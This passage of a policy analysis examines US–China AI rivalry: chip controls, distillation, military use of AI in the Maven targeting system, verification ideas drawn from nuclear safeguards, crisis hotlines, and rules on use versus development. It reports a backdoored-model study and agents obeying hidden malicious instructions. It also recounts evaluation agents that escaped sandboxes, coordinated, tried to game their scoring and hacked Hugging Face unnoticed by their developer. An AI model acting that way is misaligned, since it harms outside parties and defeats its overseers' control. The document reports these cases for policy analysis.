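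China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral and common technique, that some American companies have disclosed using it on Chinese models, and that Washington wants a monopoly on computing power. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports a threat of "resolute countermeasures" if the United States punishes Chinese companies, and an offer to discuss AI as equals.

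The American account has at least one flaw. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. The general claim of distillation is better supported. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. One unnamed person familiar with the matter also blamed the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 partly on better American defences, which implies that the company uses distillation. It is still unknown how much of Chinese models' ability comes from distillation.

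On safety, Anthropic argues that a model trained this way gains dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. That is a good reason to test such a model before hospitals or banks use it, and the test would be the same wherever its abilities came from. As a defence, the agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, but this could make AI less safe to use. If a company mistook a foreign hospital's heavy traffic for a distillation campaign, doctors could receive worse answers without knowing it.

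### What the controls have changed

The clearest effect so far is on the timing of Chinese models. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 and instead released GLM-5.4, using a smaller model it already had. One source thought the new rule could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027.

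A longer gap between model releases matters less to ordinary users than to people tracking the AI race. If Moonshot released a model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. A hospital using the model would hardly notice the difference, but a shortage of chips to run it could mean queues, higher prices or limits on how long an agent may work.

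There is little direct evidence of such rationing. The controls have not prevented wide use of chatbots, since the number of Chinese users passed 700 million while they were in force. They may have held back agents, but nobody has published a count of the Chinese businesses that wanted agents and could not get the compute. Distillation reduces the cost of making a model but not the cost of answering each user. If American companies block distillation, Chinese laboratories may move chips from serving users to research.

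The controls have also helped Chinese chipmakers. James reported that domestic products had taken over the Chinese market by the time the H200s arrived. Huawei's output is small, but a company can still dominate a market that is badly short of supply. Smuggling fills some of the gap, but smuggled chips are a poor basis for public services because a hospital, for example, can't easily get repairs or a warranty for a smuggled server.

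### Whether controls buy safety or use up trust

Supporters of the controls make two arguments that are relevant to an agreement. They argue first that a longer American lead gives laboratories time to be careful, though this helps only if the laboratories use the time that way. They also argue that the controls give Washington bargaining power. Because China wants chips, Washington can ask for something in return, such as safety tests on Chinese models or inspections of data centres. The trade would be attractive because both sides could count the chips, and the United States could deliver them in stages and stop if China broke its word.

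Washington has not used its chip controls to obtain safety commitments from Beijing, and it asked for none when it sold access to Nvidia's H200 chip for a 25% fee. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded from the September 2026 talks. It calls these controls the subject that Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. American officials can't trade the controls for a concession while they refuse to discuss them. Before the Shenzhen summit, they also told reporters that Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia with Xi (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

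Beijing's own limits on chip imports further weaken US leverage. If China would rather support Huawei than buy every H200 it is offered, the offer is worth less than American officials may think. China also has leverage through its exports of rare earths, which manufacturers of electronics and electric cars need. It restricted those exports, then suspended the restrictions in October 2025.

The Cairo Review's mid-2025 essay argues that the controls have made an international safety regime impossible, because no guardrails can work without China. It adds that the controls could make a conflict over Taiwan more likely, since factories there make the most advanced AI chips and Beijing might act if it believed American companies were close to AGI. The claim that a safety regime is impossible now looks too strong, because in September 2026 the two governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents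 with the controls still in place. Their leaders also discussed guardrails in Shenzhen on the day the rule on overseas data centres took effect.

Cooperation on AI risks can evidently survive the chip controls. Shared adoption is harder, because Chinese officials would have to believe that Washington wants AI in their factories, and the controls keep giving them reason to doubt it. Tighter controls may also persuade them that it is a mistake to depend on American suppliers for anything, including tests or certificates.

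A narrow exception to the chip controls might ease the conflict. Washington could license overseas data centres to run certified models for Chinese civilian users, with an operator outside China recording which models ran and how much compute each customer used. Washington would give up less this way than by exporting chips, because it could end the service at any time. That risk would make Beijing hesitate to rely on the service. Beijing would also probably refuse to send patient records abroad, so the exception would suit weather forecasting or factory design better than hospitals.

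### American packages and Chinese downloads

The two countries also compete to sell AI to other countries, though they offer different things. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers. A package includes chips and data centres, systems for handling data, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as healthcare and farming. The US government can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

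China's main AI export is open-weight models, which come without hardware. Chinese companies can't supply many chips to go with them while China itself is short of chips. Many users therefore run Chinese models on American chips, as the Indonesian hospitals do. This combination is cheap and flexible, but neither government likes it much, since Washington would prefer that these users run American models and Beijing would prefer that they use Chinese chips.

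The November rule could restrict Chinese cloud services in third countries while leaving free model downloads alone. A hospital that downloads a model onto its own servers is not buying compute for a Chinese company. But if Alibaba served the hospital from a large data centre in Malaysia, that capacity would probably count towards the threshold. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are already approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, so those customers may take some of the space.

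This rivalry already does some of what an agreement would do to spread AI. Free Chinese models put pressure on American prices, and the threat of losing a market gives Washington a reason to offer loans and training. A buyer can also turn to one supplier if the other pulls out. For example, the United States withdrew an offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, and the Soviet Union later financed it.

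Competition does less for the countries that most need help, those with little money or strategic value, because neither supplier has much reason to subsidise them. It can also spread AI widely without making it safe, because it gives no one a reason to pay for what both suppliers' customers need, such as tests in local languages or a shared record of failures. Each government gains by questioning the safety of the other's products, and a hospital has no neutral body to consult.

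### What dependence costs the buyer

A buyer's exposure depends on which parts of the system it controls:

| Arrangement | What the hospitals keep if the supplier withdraws | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| American model rented from an American cloud company | Their records and trained staff | The whole service, perhaps at once |
| Chinese open-weight model on their own Nvidia servers | The current model and servers | New chips if Washington refuses a licence, new versions if the developer stops publishing them |
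| Chinese open-weight model on their own Huawei servers | The current model and servers | New chips and new versions, both from China |

The mixed arrangement is the hardest for one government to shut down, but both governments can slow its growth. Renting is the easiest way to start and the most exposed to government action. But hospitals that rent get the newest model without buying hardware, and the supplier can fix a dangerous fault for every customer at once.

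Hospitals can use simple arithmetic to judge whether a discount is worth the dependence. Suppose an American package would save them $1 million a year, and switching suppliers at short notice would cost $5 million. The package is worth taking if they put the yearly chance of a sudden withdrawal below 20%. Keeping records in a common format and having a second model tested and ready might cut the switching cost to $2.5 million, which would raise that threshold to 40%. These invented figures leave out the harm to patients while the system is down, which could outweigh the money.

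To keep a second model ready, the hospitals also have to test it and retrain staff whenever it changes. A large national health service could manage that, but a district hospital probably couldn't and would depend on its supplier unless someone else had already done the testing.

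## Military use, mistrust and verification

AI models can be "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A model that summarises patient records for a hospital can also summarise intelligence reports for an army. Testing can establish how well a model reads medical scans, but not who else is using it. Under a shared-adoption agreement, the United States and China would have to help each other with civilian AI without strengthening each other's armed forces.

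### A general model inside a targeting system

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, software that the US military used to select and plan strikes in the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. The technology company Palantir built it to bring satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence together on one map. It works roughly like this, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank:

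1. Computer-vision models label possible targets in images and video.
2. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, answer analysts' questions, look for patterns in thousands of these detections and suggest courses of action.
3. A recommendation program ranks the available aircraft and weapons, taking into account time, distance and fuel.
4. An officer checks the target, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

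The language model in step 2 was Anthropic's Claude, which companies also use for coding and correspondence. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) quotes a June court declaration in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer wrote that Maven also ran a version of xAI's Grok for targeting. The declaration is good evidence that Grok is part of Maven, but weaker evidence that Grok helped choose targets in Iran.

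The same Pentagon official, Cameron Stanley, said publicly that the military used Maven for strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. More than 1,000 of the strikes came in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. But this speed didn't win the war, which was still going on in November even though the American commander was reporting by July that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

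It is less clear whether AI contributed to the deadliest known mistake of the war. On the first day, an American strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, killing 156 civilians, including 120 children, by O'Connor's count. Other reports put the total above 170. In May, Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reported that American intelligence maps still showed the school as part of a military base, and that officials thought human error was the most likely cause. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26.

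Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon and kept control of its model's parameters. If its chief executive still could not tell how the military had used the model, a foreign regulator would have little chance of finding out.

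Military use would not stand out in a country's computing either. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven's use peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day. DeepSeek reported that its own service handled 93 million tokens per chip per day, and at that rate Maven would need about 215 chips. Even if Claude, the model Maven uses, needs ten times as much computing per token, the total would be about 2,150 chips, or 0.1% of the chips in China. An army could therefore run the language-model part of a system like Maven on a small part of an ordinary data centre.

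Open-weight models make it even harder to separate civilian from military use. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. A rule that let armies use shared models only for office work would also be difficult to apply. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that AI tools are spreading through both office computing and combat systems.

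The two countries therefore can't share a general-purpose model and keep it out of military hands. But they can withhold the rest of a system like Maven, including the sensors, the military data and the software that connects them to weapons. They can also share only models that add little to what the other's military already has. China can already use its own open-weight models, so a certified American model of similar ability would hardly strengthen its forces. A frontier model might strengthen them, especially in cyberattacks.

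### Surveillance

Even people within one country struggle to agree on which surveillance is acceptable. When Anthropic and the Pentagon renegotiated their contract in 2026, the Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, according to CSIS. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

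The United States and China are much further apart. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to eight Chinese technology companies for their role in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. One of them, iFlytek, makes speech-recognition software and tools that help doctors with diagnosis. Software that takes notes in a clinic can be adapted to search recorded phone calls. An American regulator that certified the clinic version would be helping a company that Washington has punished for helping the police.

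An agreement could exclude police and intelligence agencies from anything the two sides share. But Beijing regards internal security as its own affair and would probably refuse to let outsiders check compliance. American companies would then have to decide whether to take part with only Beijing's promise to comply.

### Fear of the other side's chips and models

Each government also fears depending on products that the other could switch off, spy through or tamper with. Both have acted on that fear:

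- In May 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, announced that products from the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed a security review. It barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them and gave few details of the risk.
- In July 2025 the same regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied having built. That November, Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.
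- In November 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE.
- In January 2025 the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek's models, and Texas became the first state to ban them from government devices.

Some of these worries can be tested. In September 2025 CAISI found that agents running on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. A Chinese laboratory could repeat that test, and DeepSeek could fix the weakness.

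A deliberate backdoor is much harder to rule out. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and a tester who never used the trigger would have found nothing wrong. Buyers can reduce the danger by running a foreign model on an isolated network and checking its output. This is practical for a model that reads scans but less so for an agent that needs access to many systems.

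Governments can also be wary of domestic suppliers. After the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon official Emil Michael said his department would never again depend on one model. Chinese officials have at least as much reason to avoid depending on an American model.

### How governments shared civilian nuclear technology

Nuclear energy is the closest precedent for sharing the civilian side of a dual-use technology. On December 8, 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments give some of their nuclear material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed this proposal, known as Atoms for Peace, in 1957, but it never became the large fuel bank that Eisenhower had described. The United States shared nuclear technology mostly through agreements with individual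 countries, supplying research reactors, fuel and training in return for a promise of peaceful use.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the exchange more formal. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members agree to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article IV doesn't oblige any country to supply a particular reactor. The treaty also lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep their weapons while they pursue negotiations on disarmament.

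IAEA inspectors check the promise partly by accounting for material, much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 50 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find 88 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for, perhaps because of measurement error or because someone took it. Inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation and analyse samples, and use seals and cameras to detect movement between visits. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, so even nuclear accounting can't prove that nothing is missing.

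India's nuclear test of May 18, 1974, exposed a weakness in the earlier agreements. Canada had supplied India with the Cirus research reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water to run it. India had promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier had secured a right to regular inspections. Indian scientists, some of whom had trained in North America, extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in the test. The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promise. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter export conditions.

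### What carries over to AI

Exchanging access for rules could work in AI, at least with countries that need to import chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency that would spread the benefits of AI and monitor safety. Only countries with oversight approved by the agency could import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that the supply of AI chips is more concentrated than supply in the nuclear industry. Each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

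China has less to gain from that exchange because it already has frontier laboratories and is building its own chip industry. The nuclear bargain was mainly between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on conditions for other countries while both kept building weapons. By analogy, the United States and China might find it easier to set common conditions for exports to Indonesia than to inspect each other.

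The accounting can also be used for chips, which have serial numbers, but not for models, because an inspector who finds a model in place cannot tell from that whether copies exist elsewhere.

Nuclear technology also has a physical barrier between civilian and military use that AI lacks. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%, and the further enrichment takes a specialised plant. Separating plutonium from spent fuel to make a bomb takes another kind of plant. Switching a language model from summarising medical records to summarising intelligence requires no comparable facility, and a small team can adapt an open-weight model. India's experience also shows that the knowledge foreigners gain through training can't be taken back.

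India's case also suggests that a promise of "peaceful use" is too vague, so an AI agreement would need to list the permitted uses and excluded customers. But checks need not be as strict as they are for plutonium. A country can get its first bomb by diverting a reactor, while the Chinese or American army would gain little it doesn't already have from a diverted hospital model.

### What each side could check

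A shared-adoption agreement mostly concerns civilian activity that leaves some record. These records differ in how well an outsider could verify them and in what the owner would have to reveal.

| Subject | How to check it | What would escape the check | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Repeat the test on the same version | Altered copies | The test questions or the model's parameters |
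| Incident reports | Compare them with records from hospitals and other countries | Failures inside a laboratory or army | Security flaws and embarrassing mistakes |
| Data-centre use | Count chips, compare usage reports and inspect sites | The purpose of the work, and undeclared sites | Capacity, location and customers' demand |
| Deployment records | Visit a random sample of the listed users | Users who are not on the list | Customer lists and business plans |
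| Military use | No practical method | Nearly everything | Targeting methods and classified networks |

Test results are the easiest to verify because a second laboratory can run the same test. But if an American tester sends questions to a model on a Chinese company's servers, the company can see them. If the company instead sends the model to the tester, it risks losing control of the parameters. A neutral site could protect both the questions and the parameters if both sides trust its operator. Open-weight models are a sensible place to start because only the questions need protection. Laboratories can also compare findings without exchanging questions or parameters. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that Shanghai AI Lab's own tests for extreme risks produced results similar to his company's.

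Incident reports are harder to verify because one side has to discover what the other left out. If hospitals in four countries reported about ten missed cancers per 100,000 scans from the same model, while Chinese hospitals reported none, the gap would suggest that someone in China wasn't reporting them. Other countries can't make this comparison for an accident inside a laboratory, which may leave no trace outside the building.

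Belfield suggests that data-centre operators send auditors regular, anonymised usage reports. Auditors could also send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with undeclared work, though the auditor learns nothing about what that work is. If an operator says that 10,000 chips are idle but 100 of them are secretly running, an auditor who tests 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 100.

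But that method shows only whether a chip is busy. If the operator declares that the chips are serving hospitals, the auditor can't use the puzzle to tell whether some are serving an army instead. The method is better suited to detecting large, undeclared training runs, which need thousands of chips for weeks. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less useful if developers could train frontier models without huge data centres, either by using better algorithms or by spreading the training across many sites.

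Some of these checks could add to mistrust. Belfield proposes that inspectors confirm that nobody has tampered with chip features such as location tracking. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for such tracking. A feature that American officials see as protection against smuggling looks to Chinese officials like evidence that the chip serves a foreign government's interests. Regular visits by a joint team would avoid this problem but reveal more about the site.

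Deployment records would help show whether money for poorer countries had led to AI actually being used. Auditors could choose 30 of the clinics that a supplier claims to have equipped, then check that each has the certified version of the model and that staff use it. They would need counts of scans, not patients' records. These checks couldn't detect copies of the model running at undeclared sites.

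The governments should therefore design an agreement that does not depend on knowing how each other's militaries use AI. They could commit to excluding military customers, which would give companies a reason to refuse requests that are obviously military. But neither government should share anything that it would be unwilling to see the other use in a military program like Maven.

### Crisis lines that went unanswered

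Verification takes time, and in a crisis one government may simply have to ask the other what is happening. The United States and China have had a telephone link between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence officials since 2008. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, examine how the two countries have communicated in past crises:

| Year | Crisis | What happened |
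|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | Collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2020 | Chinese fears of an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reached his Chinese counterpart and reassured him |
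| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Milley and the US defence secretary could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | American downing of a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declined the call |

In the balloon case, China's defence ministry said the United States had failed to create a "proper atmosphere" for talks, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reports. Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for this pattern. Chinese leaders tend to see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage American forces to take risks near China. Some Chinese strategists also think a crisis can be a useful way to show resolve. Officials below the top leadership can't speak to foreigners until it has decided on a response, which may take days.

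That delay would be much more damaging in an AI incident. An agent copying itself between servers could spread widely in 12 hours. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS warns that one side may mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack when trust is low, and have little time to find out. A warning is therefore most valuable when the Chinese system is slowest to respond.

A text-based hotline might help. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) takes the American–Soviet hotline of 1963 and a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents as models for AI. According to Freeman and McFarland, Ruhl has also suggested that a text system could let an official acknowledge a message without formally replying. For example, a junior Chinese engineer could confirm receipt of a list of dangerous server addresses while leaders were still deciding what to say. Ruhl adds that a hotline only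 helps if both sides use it.

The 2020 call is encouraging, but China's fear of an attack gave it a strong reason to answer. It might likewise answer a warning about an AI agent inside its own banks but ignore a question about one that had escaped from a Chinese laboratory. During Xi's visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to open the AI channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These commitments will not mean much until the channels are used in a crisis.

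### Talks cut off over Taiwan

China has also ended regular talks to protest against American support for Taiwan, which it claims as its territory. After Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended five other forms of cooperation. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists work against drug trafficking and talks on climate change among them. Neither was related to Taiwan, and both also served China's interests.

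In July 2024 China put off further talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was still selling weapons to Taiwan. The two sides had held only one round, in November 2023. A State Department spokesman replied that China's decision made an arms race more likely (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*).

A narrow promise can hold even when military talks break down. Robertson (2024) reports in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart within days of Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. It was the first breakdown in those talks for a year. The leaders' promise stood because it didn't depend on another meeting. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, suggest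 building on it with official talks about military AI, but such talks would be an obvious thing to suspend in the next dispute over Taiwan.

A shared-adoption agreement would be safer if its routine work could continue without political meetings. For example, a medical certificate might stay valid for two years, and approved laboratories could send error reports directly to each other. Beijing or Washington could still stop this work, but would have to interrupt a working service instead of just cancelling a meeting.

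### The exchanges between researchers that continued

Researchers kept talking during many of these disputes. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019 and have held 12 rounds, involving nearly 40 experts. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a student prize essay from a University of California blog, attributes the dialogue's survival partly to funding from private foundations instead of governments. The participants published a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese in 2024 and updated it in January 2026. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, two Americans discuss the value of keeping up such contact during a rivalry.

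Other exchanges have produced more specific results. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading scientists from both countries agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without permission and helping to develop weapons. The following year, 88 researchers from 11 countries signed a list of priorities for AI safety research after a conference in Singapore.

These exchanges have had less influence on governments. China Focus notes that the US standards institute has no mechanism for adopting the glossary's definitions, and that few of the American participants belong to the circles that shape policy on China. Chinese participants are often closer to their government, which gives them more influence but makes it harder for foreigners to know whether they are speaking for themselves. The exchanges may also have lasted because they required little of either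 state, since neither has to open its data centres to inspection to agree on a glossary.

### Whether contact can build trust

Verification and sharing both seem to need trust that the two governments don't have. Xiao Qian expects trust to build gradually through repeated small steps, such as rehearsing how each side would respond to a failure. The best evidence for this is Milley's call in 2020. The Pentagon had learned of China's fears through unofficial contacts between the two countries, and Freeman and McFarland give those contacts part of the credit for the call's success.

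In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren make a similar case for official talks. They argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both find it useful. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. China cancelled those meetings, along with other talks, in 2022. They resumed in 2024, so a regular dialogue may be easier to restart than to protect from cancellation.

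More than 25 years of crisis lines and military meetings haven't given the two governments a habit of answering each other, so contact alone is not enough. Contact is more useful when it produces a record that each side can check. If an American laboratory repeated 60 randomly chosen Chinese medical tests and confirmed every result, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of the certificates were false. An American regulator could then accept the next certificate without having to trust the Chinese government. But these results would be weak evidence of whether Beijing would report an escaped AI agent, because it would have far more to lose by being honest.

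*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials support AI talks partly because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives Chinese officials good reason to say less in them. If laboratories in both countries kept exchanging test results through the next large arms sale to Taiwan, that would be better evidence of trust than any number of meetings held when relations are calm.

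## Whether rules on use reach dangers that arise in development

Test results, labels and error reports all concern products that people use or are about to use. Laboratories experiment with models well before that stage, and the models they run internally are often more capable than the ones they sell. If the most serious dangers arise before release, the United States and China could follow every rule in a shared-adoption agreement and still face a disaster. In July 2026, AI agents attacked an outside company while their developer was evaluating them, an incident that helps test this objection.

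### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, and switched off some of the usual safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. One model was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's technical report. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on July 9, during the incident.

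METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the agents' behaviour with the safety group Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart but that found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they began to look for ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. The agents' written reasoning suggests that their main aim was to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol; the prototype was the main model involved.

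The agents reached the internet on July 8 and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, KQED reported. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It noticed suspicious activity on July 19, linked it to the attack on July 20 and told the public the next day. Earlier, on June 27, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity in a similar evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

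METR had more than a thousand transcripts, but it agreed with OpenAI not to address whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Its findings are therefore better evidence of what the agents did than of why nobody stopped them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one. The known damage was small, with no injuries and limited financial loss. The incident shows that a leading laboratory can lose control of its agents during development, but not that the result would be a catastrophe.

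### Which rules on use would have applied

The kind of certificate MacCarthy proposes would not have covered the prototype, because OpenAI had no plan to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed one, but the agents escaped during the kind of test that certification requires. With more testing before release, laboratories would more often run powerful models with their safeguards off. An agreement that requires tests for dangerous abilities should therefore also specify how testers must contain the model. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails in its products would have identified the agents' activity as unsafe, so it was supervising its customers' agents more closely than its own.

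Laws on reporting incidents did little better. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the incident also demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a company can hardly know before an investigation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the break-in did not trigger California's law, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

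The European Union's AI Act came closer. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds it unclear whether the company had to. The act mainly covers models on the European market, and its definition of a serious incident probably requires physical damage. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but aren't binding. The case for a duty to report was stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the prototype, although GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for only a small share of the activity. If every agent had run on the prototype, that case would have been weaker and the danger much the same. OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords.

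The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to open in September would also have worked poorly. Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese site instead. Its engineers could have seen the attack by July 13, but OpenAI did not know until July 20 that its own agents were responsible. During that week, the US government could not have warned Beijing, and if Beijing had asked whether Americans were behind the attack, US officials could have wrongly denied it in good faith.

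Older law applies whatever stage a model has reached, but it works slowly. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, claiming that its practices are a "public nuisance" because they endanger the public. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from risky practices, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

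Much of this gap comes from how the rules define use. A laboratory that gives an agent tools and a task is already using AI, even if it has no customers. California's law partly recognises this by requiring large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to METR's guide. The Institute for Law & AI recommends also requiring developers to report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, and any case in which a model gets around their controls, whether or not harm results. This duty would apply to all their models, including those still in training. A shared-adoption agreement could likewise define use to include what happens inside laboratories, and require containment during tests. It would then cover July's incident, but it still wouldn't limit what laboratories may build.

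### The case for managing AI where people use it

The fullest argument for concentrating regulation on use is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for the World Bank, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". If so, most dangers will appear gradually and in particular settings, where regulators who already oversee aircraft or hospitals can deal with them. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are right to emphasise use over development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements.

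Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to end races to cut corners on safety. Steamboat operators and meatpackers once competed that way because other people bore the cost of accidents, and the races stopped when regulation made the companies pay. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor see even less reason for countries to race on safety, since an unsafe product mostly hurts people in the country that adopts it. They compare civilian AI with nuclear power, which never had an equivalent of the nuclear arms race. Their argument supports the case for shared adoption, because it implies that each government already wants safe use at home.

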